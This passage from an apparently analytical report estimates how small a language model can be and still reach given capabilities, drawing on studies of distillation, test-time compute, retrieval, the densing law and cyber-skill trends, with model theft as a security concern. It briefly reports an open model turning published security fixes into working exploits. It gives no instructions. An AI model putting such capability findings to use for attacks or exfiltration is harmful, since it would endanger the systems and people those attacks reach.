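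Busbridge and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple mathematical model. In the model, a teacher with limited capacity that learns patterns the student cannot learn has less capacity left for the patterns the student could. They also reproduced the effect in small networks on an artificial task. The student got worse when the teacher was too wide, and also when a teacher of fixed width was trained on too much data, so the gap does not depend on size alone.

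On-policy distillation shows a similar pattern. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using teachers that had first gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. The 14-billion-parameter student kept improving with larger teachers, from 77.7% to 87.3%. Across the experiment, teachers larger than the student added little. Students with a teacher of their own size came within half a percentage point of models that size trained directly with reinforcement learning.

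The capacity gap depends partly on the training method and budget, so it doesn't mark a minimum size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a larger training budget for the student changes which teacher is best. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with standard on-policy distillation did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When the researchers gave less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the larger teacher produced the better student.

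### When distillation saves computation

For each token, training the student takes the usual six operations per student parameter, and distillation adds about two per teacher parameter to produce the teacher's probabilities. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute per token, so distillation saves compute only if the student needs less than half as many tokens as it would without a teacher.

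Busbridge and colleagues found that training a small "student" model from a large "teacher" can outperform ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does as well or better. If the developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is more efficient.

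In the paper's example, distillation trains a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the computation and two thirds of the tokens that ordinary training needs. For a 10-billion-parameter student with a target loss of 2.2, it takes about half of each. The paper says these figures include the computation used to train the teacher, but it also finds that ordinary training always takes less computation when the teacher's training is counted, so the figures probably apply only when a teacher already exists. The calculation also allows teachers trained on up to 10¹⁷ tokens, far more text than is available, so savings in practice may be smaller.

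These budget limits should not reassure security planners much, because someone who wants a small file may be willing to pay more for training, and the large teacher models already exist.

### Reasoning traces and student size

A reasoning trace shows the student how to reach an answer, but is much longer than the answer alone. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested at which student sizes traces are worth the extra length. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, answered every training question twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on one set of answers or the other.

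Each cell in the table below gives two scores, the first after training on short answers and the second after training on reasoning traces. The students in the first two score columns were trained on 1.3 million general examples, and those in the last column on 300,000 mathematics examples.

| Student's parameters | Open-ended maths | General multiple choice | General open-ended questions after maths training |
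|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 → 22.4 | 49.6 → 43.5 | 31.8 → 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 → 43.7 | 65.2 → 65.0 | 50.8 → 38.3 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 → 55.4 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 59.8 → 48.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 → 66.3 | 79.1 → 84.2 | 66.5 → 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 → 74.7 | 82.3 → 90.4 | 70.8 → 69.2 |

Boizard and colleagues concluded that training on reasoning traces is worth the extra computation only for students with about 7 billion parameters or more, and only on open-ended tasks. Traces are 5 to 20 times as long as short answers, so for the same computation a developer could usually do as well or better by training a larger student on short answers. Much of the extra length in small students' output is also wasted, because their wrong answers are up to twice as long as their right ones.

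The threshold is different for someone who cares about file size. At equal size, traces help on open-ended mathematics at 0.5 billion parameters, and the gain is large from 1.5 billion. On these problems, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces even outscored a 14-billion-parameter student, more than four times its size, trained on short answers, by 55.4 to 53.6. Training on short answers first and using traces only for the last quarter of the data captured most of the gain in open-ended mathematics.

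Below about 1 billion parameters, distillation often makes a model worse. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions to mathematics problems. In 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored lower than it had before training. The training used only 1,000 to 2,300 problems and changed the weights through small add-on matrices, so a more thorough effort might do better. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models specialised in mathematics learn from long reasoning traces more easily than general ones do, and suggested that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject.

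### Small reasoning models beside large ones

DeepSeek made this kind of distillation popular in January 2025, when it released its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1 and six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It trained the students on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with R1. The table below gives the scores of three of the students on the AIME mathematics contest, along with scores for more recent pairs of models.

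| Small model | Large model | Test | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | R1, 671 billion (teacher) | AIME 2024 | 28.9% | 79.8% |
| R1 student, 7 billion | R1 (teacher) | AIME 2024 | 55.5% | 79.8% |
| R1 student, 32 billion | R1 (teacher) | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| Boizard and colleagues' student, 14 billion | Qwen3, 235 billion (teacher) | Open-ended maths | 74.7 | 92.1 |
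| Inkling-Small, 276 billion | Inkling, 975 billion (same developer) | GPQA Diamond | 89% | 87% |
| Inkling 2 Mini, 26 billion | Inkling 2 Small, 594 billion (same developer) | Intelligence Index | 20 | 31 |

The company Thinking Machines makes the Inkling models and had released the first pair by July 2026, according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). The models are useful for comparing sizes whether or not the larger model taught the smaller. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the 26-billion-parameter Inkling model scored the same as Qwen3.8-27B, according to the testing company's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports the score of 31 for the larger Inkling model.

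Inkling 2 Mini is well behind on the combined index but strong at programming. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), it solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, more than any other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Half of its layers run three times for each token, which adds computation without adding weights to store.

*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits. It reports scores on difficult mathematics and programming tests, including AIME 2026, in the same range as those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the leading models at the end of 2025. A program can check the answers to these tests, which makes the tests easy to train for, and the AIME problems had been public for months when the model appeared in June. However, the model also did well on programming problems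 unlike those it had trained on, so tuning to known benchmarks is unlikely to fully explain its scores.

### What transfers and what gets lost

Writing style transfers most easily from the teacher model to the student. The student models trained by Kim, Jung and colleagues learned to write long monologues full of words like "wait" and "recheck" even when their accuracy fell. A tester who reads such a monologue could easily overestimate the student's ability.

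Procedures also transfer well if the student is large enough to follow them. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning traces from three commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). Part of the gain probably came from learning to set out the steps and present an answer, because the starting score was so low. On MATH, a harder set, the same student scored only 12% to 16% after training on traces, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone.

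Some of this improvement draws on abilities the student already had. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced sentences in students' reasoning either to the teacher or to patterns the student could already produce but used more often after distillation. Sentences from the teacher were more closely associated with correct answers. Where distillation mainly brings out existing abilities, its success depends on the student's earlier training, so a student of the same size that was trained differently might fail.

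Narrow practical skills also transfer, but the transfer can depend on complete demonstrations. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks after training on the teacher's actions and full reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. It completed only 26.8% when each piece of reasoning in the training data was cut off after 250 characters, probably because it learned to stop reasoning partway through.

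Small models learn rare facts poorly from large ones. *VibeThinker-3B* proposes that checkable reasoning fits into few parameters while broad knowledge needs many, which agrees with Li's finding that models of a fixed size have improved at reasoning much faster than at recalling facts. The first two Inkling models also fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling-Small matched or beat the larger model on several reasoning and coding tests but fell behind on factual knowledge and agentic tasks.

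Performance on unfamiliar tasks can suffer as well. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, training on long maths traces cut the smallest student's score on general open-ended questions from 31.8 to 8.2, though the damage had almost disappeared at 14 billion parameters. Training on short answers to the same questions did not have this effect, so the cause was the long traces rather than the subject. Busbridge and colleagues also found that students became overconfident when trained only on the teacher's most likely token, but were well calibrated when trained on its full set of probabilities. A small student that matches its teacher on a benchmark may therefore still be much less dependable on a long task with unexpected problems.

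### Distilled models and the minimum size

If a student model passes a test, its size can become the smallest shown to be enough for that test. The teacher's size doesn't count because the student runs without it. A student's failure doesn't show that passing requires a larger model, and neither does a failed attempt at compression.

One small model's low score does not establish the limit for models of its size. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student, trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. Within a year, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (November 2025) presented VibeThinker-1.5B, which started from the same model and scored 74.4% on AIME 2025. The contest problems were different, but the number of parameters was the same, so better training probably accounts for most of the improvement. Given Li's results, a similar jump in recalling obscure facts is much less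 likely.

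## What small models gain from thinking longer and looking things up

A small model can make up for having fewer parameters in two ways without increasing its file size. It can do more computation before it answers (researchers call this test-time compute), which takes more time and electricity. It can also look up information that it does not store, which requires a disk or a connection.

### Three ways to spend computation on an answer

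The simplest way to get more from a small model is to have it reason for longer, and developers can control the length directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method called budget forcing. When the model reaches a set limit, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, so it has to answer. If the model stops too early, the software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", which prompts it to go on. A 32-billion-parameter model improved on reasoning tests when the software made it think longer.

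In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a checker picks one answer. The checker can be a majority vote, a program that tests each answer, or a model that scores them. In search, the model proposes several next steps toward a solution, a checker scores them, and the model continues from the best one. These methods are far more limited than the universal search programs described earlier.

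### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
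| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, a model needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about three million, and a model that lacks a necessary fact or idea may never succeed.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model has p = 0.5 on half the problems in a test and p = 0 on the other half, its average success rate is 25%. Using that average in the formula predicts a score of 94% after ten attempts, but the true score is about 50% and can never exceed that. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved at least once rises smoothly over large numbers of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the rise is slow, even though each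 problem follows the exponential formula, because test sets contain many problems with a tiny p, which need far more attempts than the rest.

A right answer among a thousand wrong ones is also of little use unless something can identify it. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. The chance that this answer is right is

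p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With f = 5%, a model with p = 50% ends up with a right answer 95% of the time, but a model with p = 1% only 17% of the time. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more attempts cannot help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling on two programming benchmarks whose tests miss some errors. They concluded that no number of retries lets a weak model match a strong enough model's single attempt. When accepting a wrong program carries a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

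Checking each step helps far more than checking only the result. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 0.08% of attempts, so a hundred full attempts give it only an 8% chance of at least one success. If a reliable checker examines every step and the model can try each one up to five times, the model succeeds 95% of the time and needs at most 100 step attempts. The size a model needs for a long task may therefore depend heavily on whether errors become apparent along the way.

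### Small models with more computation beside larger ones

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison. It tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics and sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model solved them. With the same total computation, the smaller model could beat one 14 times its size on questions it already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, extra attempts gained very little, as the formula predicts for p close to zero.

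To get this result, Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to revise its answers and train a separate checker. They also counted training computation, so the smaller model could use what it saved in training to produce its answers. Someone who copies a finished model doesn't get that saving. But anyone whose only requirement is a small file may accept much more computation per answer in exchange for a smaller model.

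In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that such comparisons overstate how well small models do because they ignore memory access. A language model keeps a cache of numbers for all the text so far and rereads it for every new token. The cache does not shrink in proportion to the model. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache, though its weights take up only 1.2 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B needs 8 gigabytes, about an eighth of the size of its weights. With memory access included, moving to a larger Qwen3 model was a better use of resources than longer reasoning or more attempts, up to about 14 billion parameters. For the models distilled from DeepSeek R1, the threshold was about 7 billion.

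That finding is about efficiency, so a smaller model might still reach the same score. But it does mean that a model that relies on long reasoning may need several times its file size in memory.

More recent results are mixed. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters on exam questions sorted by how many people had got them wrong. On the easier questions, the larger model won even when the smaller one used a lot of extra computation. On questions that at least 76% of people had missed, the smaller model with extra computation could beat the larger one without it. The apparent conflict with Snell and colleagues may come from how difficulty was measured. Their hardest questions were those the model almost never solved, whereas a question most people miss may simply take many steps, each of which a small model can manage. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language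 Models* (2026) also found that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained most from extra computation and sometimes overtook larger ones, though they got worse at tests of perception alone.

In the most careful accounting, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap models up to four times the usual budget, counted the dollar cost of every call, and compared the results with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The models are cheap but not tiny, and two of them have 80 and 120 billion parameters. The table shows results for the strongest of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the average cost per task.

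| Tasks | Flash, answering once | Flash, best result with extra computation | Opus 5.5, answering once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (60) | 46, $0.051 | 52, $0.176 | 57, $0.103 |
| Programming contests (100) | 99, $0.013 | 99, $0.027 | 93, $0.028 |
| Workflows in apps (160) | 78, $0.020 | 82, $0.020 | 148, $0.097 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 3, $0.307 | 3, $0.363 | 13, $1.930 |

In mathematics, extra computation closed about half the gap but cost more than using the stronger model. It would have cost slightly less at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are roughly half of those shown. Flash scored higher in programming mostly because a software library was missing. With the library installed, Opus also scored 99.

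The models lost much of the potential gain when choosing among their answers. Qwen3-Next produced at least one right answer to 38 of the 60 mathematics problems, but when it judged its own answers, it picked a right one for only 30, one fewer than it solved by answering once. In programming, the five models wrote at least one correct program in 457 of 500 cases. Choosing by the sample tests that come with each problem picked a correct program in 453 of those cases. Using the same model as judge did so in 376, largely because the judge often failed to return a usable choice.

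On workflows, where an action changes the environment and the model cannot start again, extra computation did not help overall. Having Flash review its progress every two steps cut its score from 78 to 55. Some of the other models failed because they did not produce plans in the required format, so the experiment is weak evidence of what careful planning could achieve with better software. Still, the gap between Flash and Opus is widest on the long practical tasks that are closest to the laboratories' definitions of danger.

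### The Tiny Recursive Model

The most striking case of computation replacing parameters is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) tested it on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are sets of puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

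The model has two layers, which it reuses. It holds the puzzle, a current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad six times, then the answer once, and goes through this cycle three times, which makes 21 passes through the network. It runs this procedure up to 16 times, for up to 336 passes, equivalent to a network 672 layers deep. For ARC-AGI, it does this on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and submits the most common answers.

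The small network scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, while DeepSeek's far larger R1 scored 15.8% and 1.3%. Doubling the number of layers made the small network worse at Sudoku, probably because it then memorized its small set of training puzzles.

The figure of 7 million parameters leaves out most of what the model learned. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) counted 6,829,058 parameters in the network and another 448,719,872 in a table with a row for every version of every puzzle. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 911 megabytes with the table and 14 without it. The headline figure for the one-layer networks that seemed to hold 152 bits per parameter also omitted a table, which held the missing information. The puzzle table is larger than necessary, though. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*,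 Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) replaced it with one about a fifteenth of the size, and accuracy rose.

The scores also depend on the table. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a released version of the model scored 40% with the right puzzle number and 0% with a wrong one, even though the grids were the same. The training data include the test puzzles' example pairs, so the model learns each puzzle's rule by adjusting its weights, not by reading the examples when it answers. It therefore has to be trained again for new puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that a model retrained within the ARC Prize competition's computing limits scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Training only new table rows and leaving the network unchanged gave a score near zero.

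Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the model reached most of its accuracy after the first round of refinement. Voting over 1,000 copies mattered more than further rounds, since a single pass scored 29.25%. Extra rounds do help on Sudoku. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a variant of the same size that solved 85.1% of very hard Sudokus after 8 rounds and 96.7% after 64.

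| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, or 455 million with the table | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' variant | the same network size | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Specialised system built on Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues' system | 44 million in all for ARC-AGI-1 | 84.0% | 46.7% |

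Zhao and colleagues owe much of their lead to programs that generate new training examples for the puzzles. Their result confirms that a very small network can become good at one family of problems if its developers put enough effort into that family.

None of this carries over to other tasks. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best at Sudoku scored zero on mazes, and no version can read instructions. The Sudoku version is also far larger than solving Sudoku requires. It takes up about 10 megabytes, while an ordinary program of a few kilobytes can solve any Sudoku by trying digits and backtracking.

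The current frontier test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games without instructions, so the player must discover the goal. A network that turns one grid into another cannot play them without modification. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, which needs no separate training run for each game, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The weights were the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference shows how much an estimate can depend on the software around a model.

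### Looking facts up

More thinking does little for a model that lacks a fact, as Li's tests indicated. *SSRL* (2025) trained models to "search" their own memory before answering and found that this did not help on SimpleQA's factual questions, but access to an outside source did.

Small models can improve a great deal when given a search engine. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested two on French trivia. With search, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 47% to 79%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of nearly the same size, rose from 51% to 63%. The paper suggests that Llama gained much less, despite its slightly higher starting score, because of differences in how well the models write search queries.

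A search tool helps a model only if the model uses it when needed. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions they could not answer from memory. Search raised the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast to 83%, but Mistral Small gained little or nothing because it rarely searched. It searched on only 2% of these questions when the wording gave no cue, and on 34% when the wording gave one.

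Models then have to judge what they find. *SSRL* found that the first search result anchors the rest of the answer, so models struggle to recover from a poor one. In *Look It Up* (2025), no model could answer questions about recent events without search, and none exceeded 72% accuracy with it, although the events had been widely reported. Accuracy was highest with a single search and fell with more searches. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company, but each company used its own search system, so size may not be the only reason.

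Combining several findings is harder still. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. With unlimited searches and a planning step, Qwen3 14B reached 75.33% accuracy, which beat OpenAI's o4-mini with one search (70.17%) but not with two (86.05%). Accuracy kept rising up to about three searches, unlike in *Look It Up*, perhaps because the questions needed more than one page. Questions that required combining information also benefited most from a larger token allowance, so looking things up does not remove the need for computation.

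### Where the facts go

Retrieval lowers the minimum size of the weights but not the amount of information the whole system needs. The counting bound applies to the weights and the outside store together:

bits in the weights + bits in the store ≥ log₂ M

Reference material often takes up less space on a disk than in a model's weights. The workshop's shelf of reference books, including tables and exact wording, took up an estimated 204 megabytes as model weights. As plain text it would take roughly 85 megabytes, and ordinary compression might reduce that to 25. A disk also stores rare facts as reliably as common ones.

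For broad knowledge, the reference text a model searches can take up more space than the model itself. At Shannon's rate, the text of the English Wikipedia and English textbooks comes to about 15 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of Kim's 2.5-bit file with 27 billion parameters. An estimate of the storage for a self-contained system must include both. An estimate of how much a thief must carry out of a data centre can leave out the reference text, which is available elsewhere, but must include any private documents that the capability depends on.

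If a small model looks up facts on the internet instead of storing them, the estimate of the minimum size and hardware depends on its connection and on any limit on the number of searches. Cutting the connection removes the capability only if nobody has saved the relevant pages beforehand.

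## How fast the required size has been falling

Small models now pass tests that only much larger models could pass a year or two ago, so any estimate of the minimum size goes out of date. A planner who has to protect something for several years needs to know how fast that minimum is falling.

### The densing law

The best-known measurement comes from researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

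density = size of the reference model that would perform equally well ÷ the model's actual size

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

The size of the equivalent reference model has to be estimated, in two steps. Xiao and colleagues trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text and measured their loss on correct worked answers to benchmark questions. From this they fitted a formula for the loss of a reference model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

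L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

Most of these models score about as well as random guessing on the benchmarks, so a second curve, fitted to stronger models, converts loss into a score. The curve is S-shaped because scores level off near the guessing rate and near the maximum. Finding a model's density means taking its score, reading the matching loss off this curve, and solving the formula for N, with D set at one trillion tokens.

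Xiao and colleagues did this for 29 open base models (models without later training to follow instructions) on five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. They then fitted a straight line to the highest densities:

ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.007, so the highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

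Much of the increase came from longer training on better text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference models use one trillion. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. In the loss formula, more text reduces only the second term, so longer training gives diminishing returns at a fixed model size. Better data and designs could also reduce the first term.

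Compression contributed little to the fall in required size. Of the pruned or distilled models that Xiao and colleagues checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspected that developers had not trained the others for long enough.

### Testing the law on a 27-billion-parameter model

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the size needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10.8 each year. An ability that takes 27 billion parameters today would take 2.5 billion a year from now.

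Google released Gemma 3 27B in March 2025 and its much smaller successors almost 13 months later, by which time the law predicts that a model with 2.2 billion parameters could match the 27B model. aicybr's *Gemma 4*, a guide to the new models, puts the total at 5.1 billion parameters for the smallest, E2B, and 8 billion for the next one up, E4B. Google named E2B for its 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, a count that is close to the predicted size but leaves out large embedding tables, as the headline figure for the Tiny Recursive Model did. Google gives E2B's file size as 2.58 gigabytes, or about 4 bits for each of the 5.1 billion parameters.

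The first four rows below come from the model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The last row is the April 2026 score on the combined index of Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B, 5.1 billion | Gemma 4 E4B, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% | 43.4% | 58.6% |
| AIME 2026 | 20.8% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
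| Intelligence Index | 10 | 15 | 19 |

E2B is ahead on every test except MMLU-Pro. If all its parameters are counted, the required size halved about every 5.3 months. If the smaller model has to match on every test, only E4B qualifies, and the halving time is 7.2 months. Only the "effective" parameter count gives the published rate.

Gemma 3 also ran without extended reasoning, which makes its scores easier for newer models to match. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same month, scored 59% on GPQA Diamond and 76% on MMLU-Pro in data collected by Epoch AI. E4B roughly matches the GPQA Diamond score, which implies that the required size halved every 6.3 months, but the smallest Gemma 4 model to beat the MMLU-Pro score has 12 billion parameters.

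Progress looks slower still among the smallest models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks open models with up to 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 4B 2507, from the summer of 2025, is still fourth more than a year later. According to the law, a model with about 0.3 billion parameters should have caught up with it by now, but the smallest of the three models ahead of it has 1.7 billion. Although the ranking may omit some models, on this evidence the halving time was at least ten months.

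A short test from the second half of 2026 also did not fit the densing law. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, scores 20 on the current version of the Intelligence Index, so under the law a model with about 13.5 billion parameters should have reached 20 by early December. On December 2, Artificial Analysis gave a score of 11 to MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a 15-billion-parameter model from the group that proposed the law. No open model with fewer total parameters scored higher. The test covers so few months that a single release could change the result.

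Other comparisons give much faster rates. In August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model was one point behind GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model released in June. That is a 28-fold reduction in about two months, or a halving about every two weeks. This rate should not be extrapolated, because the comparison mostly shows that GLM-5.2 was far larger than its index score required and that the choice of starting model can change the measured rate severalfold.

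### How soon frontier performance spreads

Another measure of the trend is how long it takes for a model that fits on one consumer graphics card to match the best model of any size. In August 2025, Epoch AI put this lag at 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark, for a card costing under $2,500. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the time, and a Qwen3 model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 almost eight months later. On LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it took ten months for a model of this size to pass GPT-4o. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

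In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single card with 32 gigabytes of memory would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. The forecast may still be reasonable if "GLM-5.2's class" means equal performance on all the long practical tasks people give such models.

The best open-weight models, regardless of size, follow the closed frontier more closely. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had lagged by an average of four months on its combined capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown from about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

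The lag is longer on some less common tests. It was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to twelve months on the engineering problems in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026). These lags show how soon anyone can download a model with a given ability, but they are little help in estimating how small that model can be. GLM-5.2, for example, takes up 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

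### Security skills

Measurements of security skills also mostly compare models by release date rather than size. In summer 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to work through step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the networks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

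GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 without getting larger. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the developer, Z.ai, as saying that the August model uses the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training done after the initial pass over large amounts of text. The densing law applies to base models, so GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would have the same density under it. A dangerous skill can therefore appear within two months at the same model size, and a trend in base-model density will not show it.

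By October, Epoch AI had ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. It also reported that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so this result shows that the skill requires no more than that.

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) argues that skill at recognising attacks rises with model size up to a point and then falls, because large models are good at guessing what a garbled input was meant to be. A large model may "repair" the oddity that gives an attack away, just as a fluent reader may overlook one wrong letter in a web address. The title suggests an extension of the densing law to security, but the paper makes no claim about change over time.

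The mathematics does not establish this. Let R be the share of the information about an attack that survives inside the model, ε the rate at which the model fails to restore the normal content, |Λ| the number of possible contents, and I the number of bits that the input carries about whether it is an attack. The paper's central bound is

R ≤ (ε × log₂|Λ| + 1) ÷ I

A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so I is at most 1 and the right-hand side is at least 1. R is a share and cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound does not restrict it for the basic question "Is this an attack?" The proof also assumes that later layers receive only the repaired input, but a transformer passes along the original signal too. Tan and colleagues then define usable security information as R times the model's knowledge of the world, which they acknowledge is an assumption. To find its peak, they multiply a lower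 limit on knowledge by an upper limit on R, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the product.

The paper's experiments are suggestive at best. In the Pythia models, the average internal representations of normal and malicious web inputs moved closer together as the models grew. But groups with close averages can still be easy to tell apart, and the comparison used the same layer numbers in every model, which correspond to a relatively earlier stage of processing in deeper models. The direct evidence for a peak is a curve through twelve models that differ in many ways besides size. StarCore, a smaller model fine-tuned for security, beat the others, which suggests that training mattered more than size. The skill tested is also a defender's, so the paper offers little help in estimating the minimum size of a model that could carry out attacks.

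### Why the measured rate may be wrong

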